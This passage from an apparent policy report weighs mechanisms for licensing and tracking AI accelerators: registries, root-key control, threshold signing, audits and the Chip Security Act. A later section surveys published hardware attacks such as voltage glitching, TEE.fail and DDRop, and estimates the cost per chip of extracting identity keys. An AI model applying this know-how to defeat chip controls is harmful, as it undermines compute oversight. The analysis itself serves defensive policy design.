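But all chips of the same design have the same unlocking key, and the foundry has the full layout of the circuit. In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik tested six methods of locking circuits this way. Their software recovered the key for 418 of 441 circuits, using the layout and the outputs of one working chip. Anyone who has the key can make a version of the chip with the locks already open.

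Two repairs from 2016, SARLock and Anti-SAT, made each wrong key spoil very few outputs, so such software has to try far more inputs. But this also means that a chip with a wrong key works correctly almost all the time, which may satisfy a pirate. Other researchers also found ways to locate and remove the added circuits. Muhammad Yasin and colleagues responded in 2017 with a method that removes part of the circuit's function and restores it only with the right key. In 2019, Deepak Sirone and Subramanyan broke many circuits protected this way.

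This record is a good reason not to depend on scrambled logic, but EPIC's registration procedure works without it. A chip that requires a license is already locked until an outside authority approves it. If the foundry makes an extra accelerator, the chip can generate a key and request a license, but the authority will refuse because that key is not in the registry. This works only if chips sign their requests. With the unsigned nonces in Petrie's 2025 design, someone with spare licenses could use them on an extra chip.

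A registry cannot stop a foundry from removing the license check from the chip design. Removing it takes new manufacturing masks and the cooperation of skilled engineers, and it leaves physical evidence. Inspectors could pick finished chips at random and compare their circuits with the approved layout under a microscope. This would not detect extra unmodified chips, or modified chips kept from inspectors, so the authority would also have to count wafers.

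### Apple's inspection of AI servers

Apple certifies whole servers, and does it after delivery. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI models on requests from iPhones and other devices, and Apple wants users to be confident that nobody has tampered with the machines. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process for servers built on its own chips:

1. At the factory, staff make an inventory of the server's components and take high-resolution images of them.
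2. They seal the server and activate a switch that detects opening.
3. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a unique secret in the server's Secure Enclave. A user's device refuses to send data to a server without a valid certificate.

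Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this process. In 2026 it extended the service to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, it keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can change old ones without being detected. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. It was still phasing in the full set of protections when it announced the expansion.

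The images and the second inspection make it risky to swap parts in transit, a danger that a factory certificate does not address. The main difference for a licensing authority is that Apple controls the machines it certifies, whereas the owner of a licensed accelerator might want to cheat. The authority's own inspectors would have to do the second check and return later, because a seal protects a server only if somebody looks at it afterwards. They could photograph each server at the factory and compare a random sample with the photographs after installation. Checking every component of every server would be slow, but if 90 servers in a large shipment had been altered, a 5 percent sample would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

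### Reconciling dies, certificates and scrap

An auditor can find many of these problems by comparing counts. Every die has to end up somewhere, so for each production batch:

dies made = dies that failed at wafer test + parts lost before certification + chips certified + good parts still waiting

The counts should come from different companies or machines, so that one dishonest employee cannot adjust them all. The auditor should:

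- get the number of wafers from the foundry's production equipment and compare it with the designer's order and the foundry's use of materials
- get a list of good and failed dies, by ID, from the wafer testers
- count the scrapped parts and inspect a sample before the factory destroys them
- read the number of signatures from the HSM's own log instead of the factory's database
- match every certificate to one die, one package and one public key
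- follow certified chips to a customer, the warehouse, the scrap record or the returns department.

Suppose a foundry makes 2,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and 100,000 of the 120,000 dies pass wafer test. The HSM's log lists 100,300 certificates, each covering both of a chip's signature methods. Even if every passing die became a finished chip, 300 certificates would have no matching chip.

The real gap is larger. The packaging company's records show that it lost 1,200 good dies before certification, so only 98,800 chips reached the HSM. That leaves 1,500 certificates to explain. The auditor matches them by die ID and public key:

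| What the certificates match | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A finished chip, first certificate | 98,800 | Normal production |
| The same chip and the same public key again | 1,380 | The tester lost its connection and repeated the request |
| A die listed as scrap | 75 | Somebody rescued the part or reused its ID |
| A die ID that appears on no wafer | 45 | An unrecorded wafer, or keys that were never in a chip |

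The 1,380 repeats are harmless, because both certificates in each pair are for the same key in the same chip. The factory can cancel the duplicate certificates and fix the tester. A repeat with the same die ID but a different public key would be as serious as the cases in the last two rows, since one of the keys would have to belong to something other than that chip.

The other 120 certificates need investigation. The 45 unknown dies could have come from one extra wafer with 15 bad dies. Or all 120 private keys could be in a file on a laptop, which could then sign for 120 dummy servers in a warehouse while the real servers were abroad. The auditor can ask to see the 120 chips and have each sign a nonce in a room with no network connection. Until the chips have done this, the authority should leave them out of the registry, and if nobody can produce them, it should revoke their certificates.

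Fraud can go unnoticed even when the totals match. If workers record 300 good chips as scrap before certification and take them home, the factory's records will show 98,500 certified chips and 1,500 lost parts, which still add up to 100,000. Only counting the parts in the scrap bin would reveal that 300 are missing. The stolen chips can't get licenses because they have no certificates, but they are still valuable to thieves who can bypass the license check.

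## Choosing who controls the root keys and the chip registry

Every chip's certificate leads back to a root key. Whoever controls that key can undo the factory's precautions without going near the factory.

### What each key holder can do

The root key certifies the factories' keys, which certify the chips. Whoever holds the root key could make up a factory and certify any number of chips that don't exist. Each would be only a key pair in a file, but its usage reports would carry valid signatures and certificates. The holder could also certify a second public key for a real chip. A laptop with the matching private key could then report low usage in the chip's name, even though nobody had extracted the chip's own private key.

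The holder can also revoke a real chip's certificate. Chip 4417, for example, would then get no more licenses and would stop when its allowance ran out. Revoking one factory's certificate could stop 100,000 chips in the same way.

The holder of the license-signing key can let any chip run without limit, or stop a chip by ignoring its requests, but cannot forge a usage report or a certificate. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public key is part of the chip's wiring, so if the signing key were stolen, nobody could make the chips already sold reject the thief's licenses. If the authority lost the key, every chip would use up its last license and stop. A designer can reduce both risks by wiring in the public half of a rarely used master key instead, and using the master key to certify a new license-signing key each month. Each chip must then limit how much licensed use it accepts under any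 one monthly key, or a dishonest owner could keep using a stolen one forever.

| What the holder controls | What a dishonest holder could do | What the holder could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Certify chips that don't exist, revoke real ones | Write a license |
| License-signing key | Let any chip run without limit, or refuse to license it | Forge a usage report |
| Firmware-signing key | Release metering firmware that undercounts | Hide that the firmware has changed |
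| Registry | Add or delete chips | Produce a valid certificate |

Different bodies can hold these powers, because each key pair is separate. Suppose the chip designer holds the root key, an independent company keeps the registry and a government signs the licenses. If the designer certifies 500 chips that don't exist, the government will refuse to license them until they are in the registry, and the registry company can ask to see the chips before adding them.

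The license signer is the weak point, because a chip checks only its license. A corrupt official could therefore license a chip that is in no registry. To prevent this, the chip could require a second signature from the registry company.

Dividing the powers is less help to an honest owner who fears being cut off, because any one of the three bodies can stop a chip by refusing to do its part. If each wrongly blocked 1 percent of chips in a year, together they would block about 3 percent. Owners would need some protection, such as a rule that a chip keeps getting licenses while its owner appeals.

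### Designer, government or third party

Nvidia already holds the root key for the H100's certificates. A chip designer knows what its factories made and can correct mistakes quickly, and giving it control doesn't require a new institution. But the designer earns more by selling more chips, and the buyers it might have to report are its customers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. The change doesn't prove that Nvidia hid anything, but it shows why a registry shouldn't depend on a company that loses sales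 when it finds a problem. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Some cloud companies design accelerators for their own data centers. If chip designers held the root keys, these companies would certify the chips whose work they had to report.

A government can inspect factories and prosecute fraud, and it has no chips to sell. But foreign owners would have to worry that it might revoke their chips during a diplomatic dispute. Governments can also lack staff. Transformer describes resources as extremely constrained at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office.

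*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers a related job, checking where chips are. It calls for one body to know where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands, and says this body could be BIS, the chip designers or a third party. It recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that time the chips' replies, to avoid conflicts of interest.

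An outside company could run the registry, because checking a signature takes only a public key and none of the designer's secrets. Certification is harder to hand over, because only someone at the factory can see that a private key is inside a real chip. A third party that signed whatever list the designer sent would add little assurance. A stolen root key would also do more harm than a wrong answer from a location server. An inspector can correct the wrong answer, but the thief could certify fake chips that every server would accept.

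Independence doesn't prevent theft either. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, which also hurt its honest customers, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

### Joint control

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on Yoshua Bengio's website, proposes joint control. Several governments would agree on rules, and a secure processor beside each accelerator would enforce them. Updates to the processor's firmware might need signatures from several parties, so that no party could change the rules alone. This matters most between governments that distrust each other. The drawback is delay, since the parties may disagree when a change is urgent.

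According to the memo, central chip registries would become unnecessary because each device would check its own compliance. That could work for a rule about what a single device may do, but only if the memo's own condition holds and nobody can bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering. If an owner extracted a key, an authority without a registry would be unlikely to notice the copies. The devices would also need certificates to recognize one another, so somebody would still have to control a root key.

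The best arrangement for a metered accelerator is probably to have the designer's factories certify chips under inspection, a third party keep the registry, and several parties jointly control the root key.

### Three signers out of five

In threshold signing, n parties each hold a share of a private key, and any k of them can sign together without ever assembling the key. The result is an ordinary signature that anyone can check with one public key. Many such schemes use a method of splitting secrets that Adi Shamir published in 1979.

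Here is a small example with five parties, any three of which can sign. All results are remainders after division by 101. The key is 42. To split it, a computer picks two random numbers, 17 and 30, and calculates 42 + 17x + 30x² for x = 1 to 5:

| x | Party | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip designer | 89 |
| 2 | Designer's home government | 95 |
| 3 | Another government | 60 |
| 4 | Auditing firm | 85 |
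| 5 | Standards body | 69 |

Any three points determine a curve of this kind, and the key is the curve's value at x = 0. Using the first three parties' points, the key is 3 × 89 − 3 × 95 + 60 = 42.

Suppose they want to sign a certificate whose hash is 10, and a signature is the key times the hash. Each party multiplies its share by 10, which gives 82, 41 and 95. Combining these results with the same formula gives 3 × 82 − 3 × 41 + 95 = 218, which leaves 16. The full key would have given the same signature, since 42 × 10 = 420 also leaves 16. Anyone could work backward from this signature to the key, so real schemes use operations that nobody can feasibly reverse. In these schemes, the parties can also create the shares jointly, so that no single computer ever knows the key.

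Now suppose a fire destroys the standards body's share. Any three of the other four parties can still sign. Suppose the designer and its home government then secretly agree to certify chips that don't exist. They can work out from their two shares that the key is the other government's share minus 18. But that share could be any number from 0 to 100, and so could the key, which means they have learned nothing about the key.

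The two colluders can still do damage by refusing to sign. The other government and the auditing firm have only two of the three shares needed, so they can't certify a new factory or revoke a stolen factory key. With a sixth party, three honest ones would have remained, but the colluders would also have had one more to recruit. If the colluders had stolen the fifth share before the fire, they would have three shares and could sign anything. The parties should therefore treat any share they can't account for as stolen and replace the key.

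All this assumes the parties are independent. Five agencies of one government provide little more protection than one, and a flaw in a device that all five use to store their shares could expose the whole key.

A root key signs only a few certificates a year, so people can meet and examine each one. But if a million chips ran at full speed on licenses of 10^21 operations each, together they would need a new license every second. The parties' computers would have to approve these automatically, under limits people had set in advance. An intruder would still have to break into three systems instead of one.

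Threshold versions of ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant signature scheme in Caliptra, are less mature than those for elliptic-curve signatures. Attaching three separate signatures would be simpler. With ML-DSA-87 they would take 13,881 bytes, which a certificate can easily hold.

### A public log of certificates

If three parties do collude, a public log can at least make the false certificates visible. After the DigiNotar break-in, Google engineers designed such a log for website certificates, called Certificate Transparency. Chrome has required new ones to appear in public logs since 2018.

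The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. If the log holds four certificates, for example, the operator hashes each one, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single "top" hash. The operator signs and publishes the top hash. Changing any certificate would change the top hash.

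To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. Anyone can then recompute the top hash and compare. For a million certificates, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so those people need to compare the top hashes they receive.

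If the authority accepts only certificates that come with this proof, nobody can use a secret certificate. A second certificate for chip 4417 would appear beside the first, and anyone could question it.

A certificate for a chip that doesn't exist is harder to spot than a false certificate for a website. The website's real owner can recognize it and complain, but a nonexistent chip has no owner, and the owner of a real chip may be the one cheating. Someone therefore has to compare the log with the factory's count of dies. In the audit described earlier, the 45 certificates with unknown die IDs would be in the log, but they would look normal to anyone without the wafer records.

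A public log also reveals how many chips a company makes each month, which competitors would like to know. The operator can publish entries in quarterly batches or replace chip IDs with hashes, but it can't hide the total if outsiders need to be able to count the chips.

### Privacy and Intel's group signatures

A unique key lets anyone who checks its signatures recognize the same chip again. A licensing authority that receives weekly reports could work out when a company was training a large model. If a cloud provider's chips use the same keys to reassure customers, the customers could compare the keys they saw and estimate how many chips the provider has.

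Intel designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to prevent this kind of tracking. Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li published the method in 2007, and Intel later used it for attestation in its processors. Each chip in a large group has its own private key, but the group shares one public key. When a chip signs, it proves that it has a private key Intel has admitted to the group, without revealing which one. In EPID's most private mode, nobody, including Intel, can identify the signer or tell whether two signatures came from the same chip.

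This also hides clones. If an owner copies chip 4417's key into nine other accelerators, the authority receives ten requests that look as if they came from ten genuine members of the group. The researchers who extracted an Intel attestation key in the 2018 Foreshadow attack warned that, for this reason, one compromised machine could undermine trust in all the others. EPID lets the authority reject a private key that somebody has published, or the unknown signer of a particular message, but the authority first has to know which key or message to reject.

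EPID also has a less private mode, in which a chip calculates a pseudonym from its private key and a base that both sides know. Suppose the pseudonym is the base raised to the power of the private key, again keeping the remainder after division by 101. Chip 4417's key is 6 and chip 4418's is 9. Their pseudonyms are 22 and 89 in December, when the base is 3, and 71 and 88 in January, when the base is 5. A clone of chip 4417 would also have the pseudonym 22 in December, so the authority would see too many requests under that pseudonym. With keys of realistic length, the authority could not tell that December's 22 and January's 71 were the same chip.

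This compromise works poorly with usage reports. A lifetime total of 40,362,880 units would link chip 4417's January pseudonym to its December one. If the chip reported only monthly totals, its owner could hide a busy month by withholding that month's report. The authority also couldn't cut off 40 missing chips by their IDs.

A licensing authority therefore needs ordinary individual keys, and has to protect privacy by limiting what each party sees. The registry company could know who owns chip 4417, while the license signer sees only the chip's number and total. Group signatures could still work for customers who only want to know that they are using a genuine chip, because they don't need to recognize it later.

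### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been debating a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a way of checking whether exported AI chips had gone to forbidden destinations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. In that version, the requirement would start within a year of enactment, rather than the original 180 days. Commerce could choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical methods, including periodic inspections. It would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user.

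That record would be a kind of government-controlled chip registry. The quoted provisions do not require identity keys or specify who should control root keys.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had said the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

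Nvidia has since moved toward tracking. On November 30, it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, cites Bloomberg's description of the program as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. In written testimony three days after the announcement, Huang promised cooperation with the government but took no position on the Chip Security Act.

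The act may soon become law as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of Faisal's December 4 report, the defense package had not been released but was expected within days, so the final wording may differ from the committee's version.

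China has objected to chip tracking from the start. In 2025, its cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to a press report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer points out that the location checks under discussion need neither. But a licensing scheme would let somebody stop a chip by withholding its next license, so foreign buyers would have a stronger reason to ask who controlled the keys.

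Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to go further than the Chip Security Act by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip can connect. Congress would then have to decide who issues the licenses.

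## Estimating the cost of extracting a key

Joint control of the root key does not protect the keys inside the chips, and the chips' owners may want to copy those keys. No known design makes extraction impossible, so the authority can only try to make it cost more than the owner would gain from it.

### An attacker who owns the chip

An attacker who owns the chip has no time limit and can tolerate mistakes. A company with 10,000 chips could ruin 50 while perfecting a method and lose only 0.5 percent of its computing power.

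Petrie plans for two attackers. The main one is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise. The harder one to defend against is a state that openly tries to unlock chips. It might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

### What vendors exclude

Vendors sell confidential computing mainly for data centers, where guards and locked doors keep most attackers away from the hardware, and they base their security promises on that setting.

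*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" as threats Nvidia's product covers and "sophisticated physical attacks" as threats it does not. Basic attacks include tapping the link between processor and GPU, or the server's memory. Gu and colleagues give opening the package to probe its internal wiring as an example of a sophisticated attack.

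AMD and Intel exclude more attacks. Both responded in October 2025 to TEE.fail, an attack that taps a server's memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP", its technology for protecting virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement".

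Nvidia counts a memory tap as a basic attack, but it relies on the AMD or Intel processor to protect data in the server's main memory, and AMD and Intel exclude such taps from the attacks they claim to stop.

An exclusion means only that the vendor has promised nothing. The key may still be hard to extract, but a licensing authority would need its own evidence of that.

### Six kinds of attack

- Imaging means examining a chip's fuses or circuits under a microscope. The security company IOActive used it to read secret data from the antifuses of a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, a result announced in January 2025.
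- Optical probing means shining light into a running chip and analyzing the reflection. In 2017, Shahin Tajik and colleagues used it to get the decrypted design data from a 28-nanometer programmable chip, and estimated that an attacker would need less than 10 working days.
- Inducing faults means disturbing a chip, for instance through its supply voltage, so that it makes a useful mistake. This has yielded keys from AMD server processors and from an Nvidia chip used in cars.
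- Side channels are clues such as power use, timing or radio emissions. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the company NinjaLab used them to recover signing keys from a certified security chip found in YubiKey login devices.
- Tapping memory traffic has yielded attestation keys from Intel server processors.
- Firmware flaws can expose secrets without any laboratory equipment. Cyber Defense Magazine reports that a flaw Kate Temkin found in the boot code of Nvidia's Tegra chips exposed secrets burned into their fuses.

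The AMD case is among the closest published parallels to extracting a GPU's fused secret. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that researchers took full control of the security processor in three generations of AMD server chips by inducing faults. They extracted the keys those chips use to prove their identity, as well as the secret values from which the chips derive a separate key for each firmware version. With those values, they could compute the keys for every version. In the DICE example, the equivalent would be learning S₀, and no firmware update could repair that. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

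The Nvidia car chip was a Tegra X2, used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues used voltage glitching to bypass all its startup security and extract firmware and decryption keys (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, 2021). They remark that people have known about such attacks since the early 2000s, yet vendors still seem to forget to defend against them.

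An owner who controls the metering firmware can send false usage reports without extracting the key. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes faults that revealed parts of an encryption key and others that gave an ordinary program full control of the operating system.

### TEE.fail

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator is not supposed to read. An H100 in confidential mode works with a TEE on the server's main processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic between such processors and their memory. Intel's encryption scrambles the same data at the same memory location the same way every time, and the researchers used this repetition to work out a signing key.

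The key came from a fully updated fifth-generation Intel Xeon. With the key, the researchers could sign false attestations on any computer, and Intel's checks accepted them as coming from a fully trusted machine. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys that belonged to software in a protected virtual machine, which are less valuable to an attacker than the processor's own attestation key.

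The equipment for the attack cost less than $1,000, and much of it was secondhand. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. According to the 2026 forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes about 15 minutes. WireTap, the same group's earlier attack on an older type of memory, took up to 45 minutes.

AMD plans no fix, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot update the encryption hardware in current processors. The researchers suggest software defenses, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that these are likely to be expensive. It also says there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

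A year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes a server's memory ignore selected changes. It takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed. On Intel machines, the researchers used it to forge attestations without extracting a key. The parts cost less than those in TEE.fail, but the two prices aren't directly comparable because the $159 excludes research and assembly labor and the device does a different job. Still, an estimate based on laboratory equipment from a few years ago could be far too high.

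### No published extraction of a GPU's identity key

TEE.fail extracted processor keys but not the identity key fused into any GPU. However, a forged processor attestation can help someone present another machine's GPU as their own.

The same method would be harder to use on an H100 because the GPU's main memory is inside its package, and Gu and colleagues write that opening the package carries a high risk of destroying the chip. Nvidia's encryption of the link between processor and GPU also avoids the weakness behind TEE.fail, because it mixes a changing number into every message so that identical data is encrypted differently each time.

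Nobody appears to have published the extraction of an identity key from an H100 or any other Nvidia data-center GPU, but this is only modestly reassuring. Today a copied H100 key is mostly useful for faking a confidential machine, so few people have had a strong reason to try. Under a licensing scheme, the same key could hide a chip's entire output, and a company or government that extracted one would have good reason to keep quiet.

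A recent case shows what people can do to a data-center chip when it is profitable. Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency, contains the same GPU as the A100 accelerator, with most of its memory and some of its computing units disabled. In November 2026, an engineer known as Kate induced faults to burn more of the chip's fuses, which turned the disabled parts back on. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the cost at $8. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* values the card at $2,500 and an A100 at $20,000. Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* reports that the full 80 gigabytes of memory became available on nine of the ten cards. Someone had already unlocked 64 gigabytes using only software, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*.

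Changing a chip's settings is a different task from reading its secret key, but the designer of a metered accelerator has to prevent both, because the chip would keep its license count and debugging locks in fuses along with the key.

### Grading resistance

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which approved laboratories evaluate security products. For smart cards and similar chips, the laboratory assigns points to each attack for the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and number of sample chips it requires. The laboratory scores the attack once for working out the method and again for repeating it, then adds the two scores.

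The example below uses the point values from the long-standing smart-card rules. Both attacks score zero for knowledge and for number of chips, because they use only public knowledge and fewer than ten chips.

| | Easy to repeat | Hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Working it out: time | Over a month: 5 | Over a month: 5 |
| Working it out: skill | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
| Working it out: equipment | Custom-built: 5 | Custom-built: 5 |
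| Repeating it: time | Under a day: 3 | Over a month: 8 |
| Repeating it: skill | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 4 |
| Repeating it: equipment | Specialized: 4 | Custom-built: 6 |
| Total | 24 | 33 |

A chip earns the highest grade if every practical attack the laboratory finds scores at least 31 points. The first attack, at 24 points, would limit a chip to the "enhanced-basic" grade, two below the highest.

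A high grade still doesn't guarantee that a key is hard to extract. The flaw Roche found in 2024 had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. His equipment cost about 11,000 euros.

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels of physical security:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
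| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, and erasure of secrets if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of tampering from any direction, with immediate erasure, and protection against induced faults |

A FIPS certificate alone is little evidence of how hard a key is to extract. It may cover only software, and a Level 1 module needs no special physical protection.

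No current data-center GPU appears to hold a Common Criteria attack-potential grade or a FIPS 140-3 physical level for the hardware that protects its identity key. Nvidia's white paper leaves certifications out of its scope. A licensing authority should therefore treat these chips as ungraded and pay independent laboratories to attack them.

It could also offer a public reward. Raspberry Pi offered one for extracting a secret stored in the antifuses of the microcontroller that IOActive later attacked. It raised the reward to $20,000 and paid four winners, who had used different methods. A claimed reward shows that at least one skilled team found the money worth the effort, but an unclaimed one is weaker evidence because a successful attacker might earn more by staying silent.

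### Cost per chip

An owner deciding whether to extract keys cares about the cost for each chip that becomes usable outside the rules:

cost per usable chip = (cost of one extraction ÷ number of chips one key serves) + expected losses from damaged chips

Suppose extracting a key costs $100,000, an accelerator costs $30,000 and no chips get damaged. Extraction then costs $10 per chip if 10,000 chips share a key, but $100,000 per chip, more than three times the chip's price, if every chip has its own.

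If one attempt in four destroys the chip before the attacker extracts its key, four attempts cost $400,000, ruin a $30,000 chip and yield three keys. The cost then rises to $143,333 per usable chip with unique keys, and to about $14 with a shared key.

The main attacker Petrie considers has a budget of $1 billion, and the off-switch design aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. At $100,000 each, extracting 10,000 unique keys would use the whole budget and leave nothing for buying chips.

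Nvidia's Tegra chips share a set of 64 keys in their permanent memory, according to NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*. Manufacturers can use 46 of them to protect the files they load at the factory.

An owner who extracts a chip's key can spread the cost by copying the key into other chips. If the owner copies chip 4417's key into nine other accelerators, a $100,000 extraction costs $10,000 per chip. The authority can remove most of this benefit by never licensing one identity for more computation than one chip can perform, because all ten chips would then have to share a single chip's allowance.

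The chip's purchase price is only a rough guide to what an owner would pay to extract its key. An unlicensed accelerator that earned $2 an hour would bring in about $70,000 over four years of constant use, before electricity and other costs, so a commercial cheat would lose money on a $100,000 extraction. A government that cannot buy accelerators legally and wants them for a weapons program might still pay that much.

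### When extraction becomes cheap and repeatable

Because the first extraction may take years of research and the next only an afternoon, it helps to count the development cost separately and spread it over all the chips the attacker unlocks.

Suppose a team spends $5 million to develop a method that costs $100 per attempt and destroys one chip in 50. Fifty attempts cost $5,000, ruin a $30,000 chip and yield 49 keys, so each key costs $714. If the team unlocks 10,000 chips, the development cost adds $500 per key, for a total of $1,214 each.

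| Assumptions | Every key unique | 10,000 chips share a key |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 per attempt, no chips destroyed | $100,000 | $10 |
| $100,000 per attempt, one chip in four destroyed | $143,333 | $14 |
| $5 million to develop, then $100 per attempt, one chip in 50 destroyed | $1,214 | $500 |

If each chip has a unique key, the cheap method reduces the cost per key from several times the price of a chip to about 4 percent of that price. Nobody would develop this method to attack a shared key, because one extraction with the expensive method would be enough.

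TEE.fail is a real example of this problem. Each Intel processor has its own attestation key, but the same equipment works on one machine after another. If the hands-on work takes 15 minutes per machine and labor costs $100 an hour, each key costs $25 in labor. Spread over 10,000 machines, the equipment adds 10 cents per key. One person could attack all 10,000 machines in about 2,500 hours.

Later teams can also avoid the development costs if the first team publishes its method. Designs or code for both *One Glitch to Rule Them All* and DDRop are public. In the example above, a second team that could use the first team's method would pay only $714 per chip.

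So the authority should ask a testing laboratory to estimate the cost of extracting the first key and the cost of extracting the hundredth. The latter cost matters more for a scheme meant to stop the misuse of thousands of chips.

### Countermeasures and their limits

Sensors on the chip can detect unusual voltage, temperature, clock speed or light. Petrie suggests having them reset a security block's allowance if they detect an induced fault. But an accelerator's power use can jump by hundreds of watts when a computation starts, and if this set off a sensor, an honest owner would lose the rest of a license. A less sensitive sensor can miss more attacks. Sensors also need a battery to work while the chip has no power.

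A shield is a layer of fine wires over the sensitive circuits. If someone cuts the wires, the chip can detect the break and stop using its key. Shields usually cover the side of the silicon with the wiring. Large accelerators sit upside down in their packages, so the unshielded back faces the cooler and is easier to reach. Tajik and colleagues attacked their chip through the back in 2017.

Small features offer some protection against editing. Petrie notes that chips made with processes below 7 nanometers have features smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. In the 2025 off-switch design, an attacker would also have to make thousands of precise edits to every chip. The number of edits protects the license check, but an attacker who wants an identity key held in a single signing circuit would have to target only that circuit.

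A designer could give each chip 20 identity keys in different places and require all 20 to sign every report. If each extraction had a 5 percent chance of destroying the chip, the attacker would get all 20 keys from only about 36 percent of chips (0.95^20). This helps only if the keys are separate, because a firmware flaw that let the owner use every signing circuit would defeat all 20 at once.

Keeping the key inside the logic that uses it, as Caliptra does with its key vault, is probably the most valuable protection for its cost. The key never enters main memory, so tapping that memory cannot reveal it. Side channels may still reveal the key when the signing circuit uses it. Signing less often gives an attacker fewer chances to take measurements, but TEE.fail needed only one signing operation. The circuit therefore also has to take the same time and use nearly the same power whatever the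 key is.

The strongest physical protection is an enclosure that erases its secrets when somebody opens or drills into it. Some hardware security modules work this way and have reached the highest FIPS level. They typically hold their keys in battery-powered memory, which can be erased at once. A fused secret is harder to destroy quickly, so an accelerator would need to derive its keys from both the fused secret and a second secret in battery-powered memory.

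An accelerator is much harder to enclose than a security module. An H100 can use 700 watts, and a server with eight of them about 10 kilowatts, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians also need to replace broken parts.

False alarms add to the cost. Suppose one server in 100 has a false alarm each year, and its eight chips are worth $240,000. If an alarm made the chips permanently useless, the average loss would be $2,400 per server per year. If an inspector could instead visit, check the chips and certify new keys for $5,000, the average would be $50. That makes an enclosure affordable, but only if the authority has inspectors who can come quickly. An owner who had tampered with a server could also report a false alarm and ask for new certificates, so the inspector has to examine the hardware before certifying it again.

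## Checking that a real accelerator is answering

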